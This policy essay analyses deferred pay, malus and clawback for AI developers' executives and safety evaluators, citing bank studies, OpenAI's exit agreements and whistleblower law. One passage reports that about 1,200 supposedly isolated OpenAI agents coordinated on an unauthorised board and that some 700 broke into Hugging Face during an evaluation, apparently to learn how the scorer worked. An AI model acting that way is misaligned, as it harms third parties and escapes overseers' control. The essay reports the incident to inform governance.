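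The example so far assumes that the company leaves the rest of her contract alone. Hoffmann and colleagues' main objection to deferral rules is that the company will change it. Shareholders decide how much care to pay for, and bank shareholders want too little because taxpayers bear part of the cost when a bank fails. A rule about the timing of bonuses makes some contracts more expensive than others, much as a tax would. Shareholders then choose a contract again, but what they want from it hasn't changed.

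For example, suppose a company finds it cheapest to delay bonuses by five years. With that delay, it would spend $1 million on bonuses to get careful risk management, or $200,000 to get lax risk management. In the simple model, a rule requiring a delay of at least ten years raises both costs by 36 percent, because the company has to compensate the manager for the longer wait. The extra cost of careful management rises from $800,000 to almost $1.1 million, and a fifteen-year minimum raises it to nearly $2 million. As the required delay grows, the company will settle for less and less care, so a strict enough rule always backfires.

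A moderate minimum delay on bonuses works best when the manager has good offers elsewhere. The company must match those offers, which fixes the total value of her pay, so it can get more care only by paying her later, when the bonus can depend on a longer record. Contracts that demand a lot of care therefore already have long delays. A minimum slightly longer than the company's usual delay affects only contracts that demand less care, and the company can avoid the extra cost by asking for more. When managers have weaker offers, the effect depends on how quickly information about their work arrives, and even a mild rule can reduce care.

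Top AI researchers have good offers. Meta offered a few people as much as $1 billion, according to Jacobs. On this theory, a moderate deferral rule would have a fair chance of working for them. But if the rule is too strict, companies that face strong competition for staff move money from bonuses into fixed salaries, which they can pay at once. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat such a rise in salaries as a sign that the rule is too strict.

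They also find that a deferral rule alone can achieve the best available result only if shareholders' interests are fairly close to the public's. Bank capital rules bring those interests closer by making shareholders bear more of the losses when a bank fails. AI developers face no closely comparable rules, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. A developer could defer pay voluntarily, but it would probably design the scheme to prevent losses to itself.

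### An experiment with loan officers

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) tested delayed bonuses on experienced loan officers from Indian banks. Just over 200 officers together made more than 14,000 decisions on whether to approve real applications for small-business loans. The researchers already knew which loans had been repaid, so they could pay each officer according to the results.

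Some officers earned a bonus for every loan they approved, while others earned money for approving good loans and lost some for approving bad ones. In part of the experiment, officers also had to pay 3 rupees to open each additional section of an application, which let the researchers measure how much effort they were willing to put into reviewing it.

Penalties for bad loans made the officers examine loans more carefully and lend more profitably. But when Cole and colleagues paid the bonuses 90 days later, measures of effort fell by 5 to 14 percent. In one comparison of officers who faced penalties and had to buy information, the loss was larger, and the delay eliminated the benefit of the stronger incentive. Compared with officers on a weak, immediate bonus, those paid at once bought about 1.2 more sections, while those paid after 90 days bought about 0.5 fewer.

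This is good evidence that waiting weakens a bonus, but the study tests only half of the argument for deferral. The outcome of each loan was already known, so the delay revealed nothing new about an officer's judgement. In practice, a bank would learn something by waiting, and on these loans it would learn most of it quickly, because more than 90 percent of defaults came within the first five months. The sums were also small, at about one and a half times an hour's wage per session, and an executive with $160,000 at stake may be more patient.

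Delay also weakened harmful incentives. Loan officers who earned a bonus for every approval accepted more bad loans, but the loans they approved were more profitable when the bonus came 90 days later. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If it holds for AI developers, deferring the bonuses of a team that ships a model might reduce the pressure to meet its release date, even without malus.

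The bonuses in the experiment may also have changed the officers' honest opinions. The officers gave each applicant a risk rating that had no effect on their pay. Those who earned a bonus for every approval still rated the same applicants as safer, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They may have looked less carefully, or wanted their ratings to match decisions they had already made. Either way, an evaluator who is sure that a launch bonus doesn't affect her judgement could be wrong.

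### What happened at banks

Studies of real banks are less conclusive, because regulators changed many things at once after the financial crisis. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna studied the UK's first pay code for banks, which included deferral. They reported that UK banks contributed less to risk in the financial system afterwards, but more of their chief executives left. Regulators were also making banks hold more capital in those years, so it is hard to say how much of this deferral caused.

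Stefano Colonnello and colleagues found that banks offset the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses with higher fixed pay. Hoffmann and colleagues cite this as support for their prediction about salaries. However, the cap limits the size of bonuses rather than when they are paid, so the finding shows more about how banks respond to pay rules than about what deferral achieves.

Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal studied the pensions and deferred pay that US bank chief executives stood to lose if their banks failed. Banks whose chief executives held more of this pay in 2006, relative to the shares they owned, had a lower risk of default during the financial crisis. But no regulator had required this pay, so it may not have caused the lower risk. Cautious executives may have preferred it, or cautious boards may have offered it.

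Studies of banks give some support to the idea that senior people are more careful when they have money at risk, but none isolates the effect of a deferral rule. They also don't cover anyone whose job resembles an evaluator's.

### Rivals who buy out deferred pay

Someone who resigns normally loses her deferred pay. A rival that hires her can replace it, in what banks call a buyout. This is fair to a person who did nothing wrong, but it also lets a careless one avoid the penalty. If the executive suspects that a model she approved has a fault, she can move to a competitor, receive $160,000 there and keep it whatever her old employer finds.

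To address this problem, UK regulators generally require that the new employer be able to reduce a buyout award if the old employer later finds misconduct or a serious failure of risk management. Small firms don't have to follow these requirements, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The system relies on the old employer to report what it finds and on the new employer to act against somebody it has just hired.

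AI developers have no such rule, and another $160,000 would make little difference to a recruiter who can offer millions of dollars. Developers could put similar terms in their contracts, but they would need to be careful because competition law restricts agreements between rival employers about pay. A regulator could more easily impose the same terms on all of them.

### Selling early

Deferral also has less effect if the executive can sell most of her other shares. Anthropic's 2025 buyback let staff sell some of their shares long before anyone could know how its models would turn out. Its stock-market listing in November 2026 let them sell far more. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. These were worth about $26 billion at the issue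 price. Including shares held by some other shareholders, up to 1.6 billion could be sold within 76 days.

The founders faced tighter limits, but each intended to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, according to Mint. At $83 a share, that is about $280 million each. They can eventually sell or give away 98 percent of the shares they held at the listing before losing their vote in the special share that controls the company. A founder could therefore keep a say in which models Anthropic releases after giving up nearly all financial stake in how they turn out.

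A lock-up delays such sales without making anyone answer for bad decisions. A founder who can't sell until next November loses money if the share price falls, but the company would need a malus clause to cancel his shares for approving a dangerous model.

Early sales have some benefit, because an evaluator who has sold her shares has less to lose from a warning that lowers the share price. A developer could let her sell freely and still defer part of her pay in cash. For executives, it would make more sense to restrict sales for some years after each major release and let the compensation committee cancel some of the restricted shares.

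### The price of resigning

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He announced his departure in a post warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

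Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing and said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that companies under pressure to race would skip steps in their oversight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him publicly without resigning. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

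Coxon's case shows that unvested equity doesn't keep everyone from leaving. We can learn little from it about how many people unvested equity does keep, because those who decide to wait don't make the news. Coxon also still had his OpenAI shares. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, left after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

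Suppose an employee receives $4 million of stock that vests evenly over four years, with the first $500,000 vesting after six months. If she resigns to give a warning after four months, she gets nothing, but if she waits two more months, she gets $500,000. She gives up the other $3.5 million either way. The six-month rule therefore gives her a strong incentive to delay the warning by two months, which could be long enough for the company to release another model.

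Deferral could make this worse. If a company holds back $160,000 of an employee's bonus every year and pays each amount four years later, she eventually has $640,000 waiting at any time. With a seven-year delay, she has $1.12 million. Unlike a single grant of stock, this amount doesn't shrink as she stays, because each new deferral replaces the one that has just paid out. If she would lose all of it by resigning, a scheme meant to make her more careful also gives her a reason to stay quiet.

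A company can avoid this by letting people who leave keep their deferred pay, on the original dates and subject to the same reviews. An employee who resigned to speak publicly would not lose her deferred pay for doing so, as long as the company couldn't treat her criticism as grounds for malus. This would also solve most of the buyout problem, because a rival would have no forfeited pay to replace and a careless executive could still lose pay over her old decisions. The company would lose a way to retain staff, which may be why employers usually prefer to cancel the pay.

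### Executives or evaluators?

Deferring pay makes most sense for people who decide whether to release a model. They choose how much risk to accept, they can delay a launch to get more evidence, and they often gain the most if it goes ahead. Their mistakes may also take years to appear.

Deferring part of a year's pay would mean little to the richest staff. Dario Amodei received about $13.3 million of equity in 2025. If Anthropic had deferred 60 percent of it, as the UK might require for a senior banker, about $8 million would have been at stake. The shares he already owned were worth almost $20 billion at the issue price. To have much effect, malus would have to cover some of those shares, which would need his agreement. If he agreed to put a tenth of them at risk for four years after a major release, he could lose about $2 billion, though even this would be small compared with the worst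 harms a model could do.

An evaluator doesn't decide whether to release a model, and she can search carefully and still miss a danger. If the company cancels her deferred pay whenever a model she cleared causes harm, it partly punishes her for bad luck.

She might also become too cautious. Suppose she has $160,000 deferred for four years and thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault. Clearing it costs her an average of $2,750 (5 percent of $55,000), while a false alarm costs her nothing. She therefore has a small reason to warn about almost any model, and executives may learn to ignore her. The company could penalise false alarms, but then she would have a reason to keep doubts to herself.

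If a developer defers an evaluator's pay, it should probably keep the amount small, pay it in cash and limit malus to serious misconduct, such as hiding a result or reporting a test she never ran. A retest a year later would often reveal such misconduct, so she wouldn't need to wait four years to be paid. The head of a safety team is a harder case. If a release needs her signature, she shares in the decision, so it is reasonable to defer more of her pay for longer. But if executives can overrule her, she shouldn't lose money over a release she advised against.

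## When can pay be taken back, and can that power be abused?

Even if a company limits malus to serious misconduct, somebody has to decide what counts. The stakes are higher with clawback because the employee already has the money. A company that can take pay back from an evaluator who hid a danger may also be able to threaten one who talks about it.

### The parts of a clause

Suppose an AI developer pays an executive a $400,000 bonus early in 2027, then learns in 2029 that she had approved a release based on a test she knew was faulty. Her contract determines whether the company can recover the money.

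The clause has to cover her job, and many cover only top officers. It also has to name a trigger that fits what she did. It may require fault. If it doesn't, the company only has to show that the event happened, which is quicker but lets it take money from people who did nothing wrong. A look-back period limits how old the pay can be, so the company could recover her bonus under a three-year clause but not a one-year clause. The compensation committee usually makes the decision.

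Even when a company is entitled to take pay back, collecting it can be hard. An employee who paid 45 percent tax on $400,000 kept $220,000. If the company demands the full $400,000, she must try to recover the $180,000 in tax from the authorities, who may refuse. Demanding only $220,000 weakens the deterrent. She may also have spent the money on a house, in which case the company can sue her, accept instalments or deduct the debt from pay it still owes her. Cancelling shares she hasn't yet received avoids most of these problems, so a company that can do this will probably do it first.

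### A US rule about accounting errors

In 2010, Congress told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed companies adopt clawback policies. The SEC published the rule, Rule 10D-1, 12 years later in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022). The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then wrote matching standards, and a company that doesn't comply can lose its listing.

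The rule covers current and former executive officers. It applies when a company restates its accounts, even if the executive had nothing to do with the error. The company must recover any extra pay the executive received in the three financial years before the restatement because the accounts were wrong. For example, if an executive earned a $1 million bonus on the reported profit and would have earned $700,000 on the correct one, she owes $300,000 before tax. The company can't insure her against the loss. It can forgo recovery only in a few cases, such as when outside lawyers would cost more than the sum at stake.

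Recoveries have been rare so far. In April 2025, the department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 in executive bonuses after it had misclassified more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years, according to Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). But National Law Review reports that the share of companies disclosing that they had checked whether executives owed money rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025.

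The rule covers only executive officers and accounting errors, so it doesn't apply to risk evaluators or safety failures. Even after an accounting scandal, it wouldn't require Anthropic to recover the options and RSUs that Dario and Daniela Amodei received in 2025, because those awards depended on how long they served and on the company's listing, not on financial results or the share price.

The SEC would probably need a new law to add a safety trigger, because the 2010 statute specifies a restatement as the trigger. The law firm Latham & Watkins argues in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* that the existing rule already goes further than Congress allowed.

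In 2026, the SEC invited comments until July 20 on a proposal to require much less disclosure of executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure*, which stressed that nothing would change before a final rule. On August 26, the SEC sent the White House a proposal called "Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform" for review, as Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026) reports. Less disclosure would make it harder for outsiders to see whether an AI developer's executives could lose pay over safety.

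British bank regulators use wider triggers. Banks must be able to recover bonuses when an employee misbehaves or makes a serious error, or when risk management seriously fails. An AI developer could adapt this wording without waiting for a regulator.

### What Wells Fargo took back

In September 2016, US authorities fined the bank Wells Fargo $185 million. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened about two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. A week after senators questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, the board announced that he would give up $41 million of unvested stock. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, would lose $19 million.

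The outside directors then investigated for six months. In April 2017 they took back another $28 million that Stumpf had received the year before from an old stock award, and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's options. The two executives lost about $135 million in all. Only the $28 million, roughly a fifth of the total, had already been paid out.

Rule 10D-1 would not have required any of this, because the scandal didn't lead to a restatement. The unauthorised accounts had brought in only a few million dollars in fees. The directors could act because the bank's own pay policies gave them more discretion.

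Wells Fargo's board was late to use this power, since the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in 2013 that sales pressure was leading staff to open accounts without permission. Lower-level staff had more to fear than the executives did. The bank fired a manager who had reported suspected fraud by two bankers, and in 2017 US labour officials ordered it to rehire him and pay him $5.4 million. The case is good evidence that a board can recover large sums once a scandal is public, but it doesn't show that the prospect of losing pay made the executives more careful beforehand.

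### Fewer errors, or fewer admissions?

Research on company accounts gives a better idea of whether clawback changes behaviour. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) compared 343 US companies that had voluntarily adopted clawback clauses by 2009 with 1,840 that had not. The adopters eventually restated 11.9 percent of their annual accounts from before they had a clause and 1.3 percent of those from afterwards. Adoption was associated with a fall of about 8 percentage points in the share of accounts restated, after allowing for other differences and for trends at the companies without clauses.

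Some of this could reflect undiscovered errors, since errors took 15 months on average to find. But the result held when Chan and colleagues left out the final year. A more serious worry is that executives with pay at risk became less willing to admit errors.

Jonathan Pyzoha tested whether clawback policies make executives resist correcting their companies' accounts. He asked 112 senior finance staff at listed companies to imagine that an auditor had proposed a restatement that would cost them pay under a clawback policy. When the auditor seemed less competent, those with a lot of incentive pay were about 40 percent less likely to agree to the restatement than those with little. Rachel Thompson found a similar pattern in real accounts. Companies can correct a smaller error quietly in their next accounts instead of announcing that the old ones were unreliable. Companies with clawback clauses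 were more than twice as likely as those without to use the quiet method for errors that may have been serious. Rule 10D-1 now covers both kinds of correction, so using the quiet method no longer avoids a clawback.

Executives can also switch to a kind of manipulation that doesn't trigger a clawback clause. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, matched 236 companies that had adopted these clauses with 236 similar companies that had not. They studied two ways to make profits appear higher. A company can skew its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that nearly all its customers will pay their bills, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research this year. Auditors may challenge the estimates but have no reason to object to a smaller research budget.

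After companies adopted clawback, manipulation of profits through accounting estimates fell by about 2 percent of assets, while manipulation through real business decisions grew by nearly 4 percent of assets. About 58 percent of the adopters made this switch, compared with 30 percent of other companies. Total manipulation didn't fall, and may have risen slightly. Companies that switched had higher profits and share prices at first, but these gains disappeared within three years. Biddle, Chan and Joo (2023) also found that clawback led managers to move money from research into buildings and equipment, which made their investment less efficient.

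The switch happened mainly at fast-growing companies and those with many short-term investors. This is a bad sign for AI developers, which are growing very fast and have begun to list on the stock market. If a developer took pay back only for skipping a required test, managers under pressure could shorten the list of required tests.

The first results from the compulsory rule are more encouraging. Researchers at the Leeds School of Business and a colleague studied US companies from 2019 to 2024 and found that those newly subject to clawback hired more accountants and paid more for audits. The researchers found no sign that boards raised chief executives' pay to make up for the risk, or tied it less closely to performance. But restatements often take years to appear, so it is too early to say how much misreporting the rule prevents.

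### A laboratory test of malus

The effect of a pay clause is hard to isolate in company data, so researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics ran an experiment, reported in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019). Participants first chose how to invest a hypothetical inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then chose from the same six assets as investment managers at an imaginary bank and could earn real cash bonuses.

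The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three schemes. The first paid a bonus in proportion to any positive return, and the second capped that bonus. The third, a malus scheme, paid the uncapped bonus only if the asset didn't lose money in the following period. The experiment did not include clawback, so nobody had to hand back money they had already received.

Participants with the simple proportional bonus took more risk than they had with their own inheritance. Those with a cap or malus chose high-risk assets less often. But when they had to reach a high target to earn any bonus, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

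The team also measured participants' effort by letting them do sums by hand to reveal more assets to choose from. Its poster, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, reports the results.

| Bonus scheme | Average sums attempted | Share who attempted none |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 11.5 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 19.3% |
| Malus | 10.3 | 6.8% |

The cap seems to have discouraged some people from searching at all, whereas malus had no clear effect on effort. This makes sense, because a cap limits what people can earn from a good search and malus does not.

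In a second experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that paying people according to how they ranked against their peers made them take more risk and greatly weakened the effects of a cap and malus. But people took less risk when their bonus also depended on their team avoiding a loss.

The experiments suggest that malus is unlikely to have much effect if a developer also pays an executive $50,000 to launch by the end of the quarter, or rewards her for beating a rival to release. However, the sums were small and the participants were not running a bank.

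### Three triggers and the attack on Hugging Face

An AI developer that wanted a safety trigger would have to write one. Three possible versions would allow it to cancel or recover pay in the following cases:

- **Serious harm:** the employee was responsible for a model that seriously harmed people or organisations outside the company.
- **Breached procedure:** she knowingly or recklessly broke a written safety procedure, whether or not any harm followed.
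- **Concealed finding:** she knowingly hid, altered or delayed a safety finding, or told someone else to.

An incident at OpenAI shows how differently these would work. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had likely carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

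Any misconduct by an OpenAI employee in what follows is hypothetical.

The serious harm trigger would be the easiest to set off, since a break-in at another company is hard to dispute. It would be much harder to decide who was responsible, which could include the people who trained the model, designed the evaluation, built the isolated network or approved a test with so many agents. The people closest to the event ran the evaluation and may well be safety staff. Their job is to discover whether a model can break into computer systems, so if they lose pay when it does, they have a reason to run gentler tests. A company could limit this trigger to the executives who accepted the risk and set the security budget, but it would still punish some of them for bad luck.

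Taking back pay for mistakes would also discourage reporting. Suppose an engineer realises that a mistake of hers let the agents out. She will lose $160,000 if the company finds out, and she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will find out without her report. Reporting would cost her $160,000, while staying silent would cost her $64,000 on average. The company could add a penalty for concealment, but it would have to exceed $240,000 for silence to cost her more than reporting. It would do better to waive the penalty for honest mistakes that people report promptly, which would remove her financial reason to stay silent.

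The breached-procedure trigger is fairer to her, because it requires more than a mistake. Suppose she had to check that the agents couldn't reach the internet, and she signed the form without checking. Network logs and the signed form could prove this. If her manager had told her to skip the check, he would be liable too. But if everyone followed a procedure that was too weak, nobody would lose pay, not even the executives who approved it. Managers could protect themselves by writing vague procedures. Colleagues might also hesitate to mention a skipped check if it would cost a friend $160,000.

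Under the concealed finding trigger, nobody would be liable for the break-in itself. Suppose the engineer had noticed the message board before the attack, and her manager had told her to leave it out of her report so that the evaluation could finish on time. Only the manager would be liable. The company would need messages, draft reports or witnesses to prove what he knew, which is usually harder than proving that someone skipped a check. He could also avoid liability by making it clear he didn't want to hear about problems, so the clause should cover people who deliberately avoid finding out. The advantage of this trigger is that staff would risk losing pay for hiding a problem but not for reporting it honestly.

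The concealed finding trigger looks best for evaluators, perhaps extended to cover reporting tests they never ran. Executives can change a weak procedure, so it is reasonable to apply the breached procedure trigger to them as well. A company that uses the serious harm trigger at all should limit it to the deferred pay of its most senior people.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI has also used the possibility of losing equity to discourage former staff from criticising it. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees received an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to her report, quoted by the blogger Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign the agreement or later broke it could lose all their vested equity. For many people, this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

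Employees who resign expect to lose their unvested shares, but these terms also threatened pay for work they had already done. According to Business Insider, Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

The agreement came to light partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign it when he left in April 2024. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Piper's report appeared days after the leaders of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

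The day after the report, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the company's papers and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Vox published a second report on May 22 that cast doubt on this. It included company documents from April 10, 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. A termination letter required people with vested units to sign a release within 60 days to keep those units. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed that letter, according to a Vox passage quoted by Hasnain, another blogger. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a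 month earlier. Vox also reported that some people had only seven days to sign their exit papers, and that OpenAI could exclude former employees from tender offers, which could leave them with shares they couldn't sell.

OpenAI didn't have to cancel anyone's equity for the threat to work. Suppose a departing evaluator has $3.4 million of vested shares and thinks there is only a 5 percent chance the company will cancel them if she refuses to sign the exit agreement. Refusing still costs her $170,000 on average. If she signs, she can't explain her silence, so outsiders may take it to mean she has no concerns.

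On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released most of them from their promises not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI removed the terms from its standard exit papers. In June, it said former employees could take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

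What Altman knew is still disputed. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge". This is one former employee's allegation, and Markov had since joined Anthropic, a rival. Whatever Altman knew, the documents alone show that OpenAI kept the threat in its exit papers for years.

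### Making clawback harder to abuse

A clawback clause written for safety could serve the same purpose as OpenAI's exit papers if its trigger were broad enough. A reasonable-sounding trigger such as "conduct that damages the company's reputation" covers almost any public warning about a dangerous model. The clause should list what the company cannot punish, including criticism, resignation, an honest error of judgement and a refusal to sign an exit agreement.

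The people who decide whether to take back pay also need some independence from the case. The head of research shouldn't judge an evaluator who delayed his model. A compensation committee is better, though at Anthropic its members are paid mostly in stock. For cases that involve safety staff, the company could give the decision to an outside arbitrator who is paid a fixed fee and bound to keep the company's information confidential. The evaluator should see the evidence, have a chance to answer it, and be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved. Keeping the disputed money in a separate account until the case is settled would stop the company from gaining by delay.

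An exemption for good-faith reports has to cover people who turn out to be wrong. An engineer who reported on July 14 that OpenAI's agents might have attacked Hugging Face would have had only part of the evidence. She should keep her pay if she had reasonable grounds, even if the attacker had turned out to be someone else. If she had deliberately switched off a safeguard, the exemption shouldn't fully excuse her, but reporting it could reduce her penalty.

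Under wage law in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, employers generally can't take back wages they have already paid, and an earned bonus counts as wages. But in 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled that Citigroup could keep the unvested shares of a broker who had resigned, because he had not yet earned them. A developer there therefore has a stronger legal case for withholding a bonus if it defers the bonus and states in advance that the employee earns it only after a review. It is less clear how these rules apply to vested stock. These limits are another reason to prefer malus to clawback for evaluators.

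### Legal protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most risk evaluators. A developer can't use a contract to stop these employees from reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, or retaliate against them if they do. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act sets a high threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

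An evaluator who reported the agents' message board might not meet this test. She might have to rely on an older California law that protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, which could well include hacking another company.

Neither law gives much protection to someone who takes a safety concern straight to the public. Jacob Coxon's resignation post did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law, and his work on pretraining would probably not have made him a covered employee under SB 53.

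The EU's whistleblower directive goes further in some ways. Employers can't punish a protected report with pay cuts, withheld promotions or bad performance reviews, and a contract can't waive these rights. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered a loss, the employer must prove it had another reason for the action. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. But it concerns breaches of law, so a report about a dangerous but legal model may fall outside it.

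In the 2024 version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The policy also provided a way for staff to report breaches of it anonymously. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's earlier severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

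A company can change its policy, and Anthropic rewrote this one extensively in February 2026. An evaluator would be safer with the same promise in her employment contract, where the company couldn't remove it without her agreement. Even then, her manager could give her a smaller stock grant next year and say her work had been disappointing.

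## What can measurable targets for AI safety work capture?

A measurable target is a number or yes-or-no result, fixed in advance, on which pay or promotion depends. It gives an evaluator some protection from a manager who dislikes her findings, because the manager would find it harder to call her work disappointing if they had already agreed on what she had to achieve. But it also shifts her effort towards whatever the target counts, as in the model with two tasks. Whether she and the public benefit depends on what the company chooses to count.

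Targets for safety work can cover resources, activity, test results or events in use.

| Kind of target | Example | What a good result shows | How to reach it without making models safer | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | A fifth of computing power goes to safety | The company gave up something it could have used elsewhere | Count old or idle chips, or relabel ordinary research as safety | Executives |
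| Activity | Staff finish all listed tests before release | Somebody did the planned work | Shorten the list or rush the tests | An individual or a team |
| Test results | The model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests | The model did well on those requests in those conditions | Choose easy tests, or train on similar requests | Several teams together |
| Events in use | No break-ins, or a report within two days | What happened outside the laboratory, as far as anyone noticed | Look less hard, or avoid calling something an incident | A response team for speed, the whole company for the number of incidents |

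### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but reportedly never delivered it. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant equal shares each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

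If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20 units by July 2027. At a steady rate, about 4 units would have been due by May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team. If OpenAI could leave most of the units until the final year, handing over 1 unit by May 2024 would have been on schedule. The promise also covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If its supply then grew tenfold, 20 units would be 2 percent of the new total.

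According to Kahn's sources, the team had to rely on a regular computing budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more between reviews. Tech Brew reported that the New Yorker, in April 2026, put the team's share of computing power at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

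A resource target tied to pay would have to be much more exact. For example, the company might promise the safety team a certain number of hours each quarter on its newest chips, which an auditor could check against usage logs. Executives who decide how to divide the chips would lose part of their bonus if they fell short. The safety team's own pay shouldn't depend on this target, since the team can't make executives hand over chips. If its members earned more for using more computing power, they would also have a reason to run pointless jobs.

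Meeting even a well-written resource target shows only that the company gave up resources. A team could receive its full one-fifth share and use it for research that doesn't improve safety.

### Deadlines that Anthropic sets for itself

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it began requiring itself to publish a list of what it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" safety goals. As of October 19, 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had five goals with target dates. For example, the company aims to have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human help by January 2027, and to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The Roadmap doesn't tie these goals to pay, but it shows what safety targets might look like, and it includes a log in which Anthropic grades its own progress.

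One of Anthropic's finished goals would make a fairly good target. The company runs a bug bounty that rewards people for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* reports that its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The comparisons covered eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks to months.

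This goal measured the team against people outside the company and counted finding holes as success. A team that earned a bonus for having few holes would have a reason to search badly. But Anthropic chose the questions, ran the comparison and judged the result. A company with a financial stake in such a contest could also make it easier for its own team to win by offering outsiders small prizes.

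Some of the other goals were hard to fail. For example, Anthropic promised to write an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data, and then either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report on March 29, three days early, and announced in May that it wouldn't set a new goal. A bonus for meeting this goal would have paid someone for producing a document, regardless of its contents.

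Deadlines can also move for good reasons. The first phase of a project exploring how Anthropic would operate under extreme security was due on May 15. Ten days beforehand, the company postponed it to September 30 because it thought other security work would do more good in the meantime. In October, it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not focused on the physical security controls in its plan. If the team had been offered $50,000 for meeting the May deadline, it would have had a reason to resist moving to more useful work, and a friendly manager could have let the team keep the bonus by changing the date.

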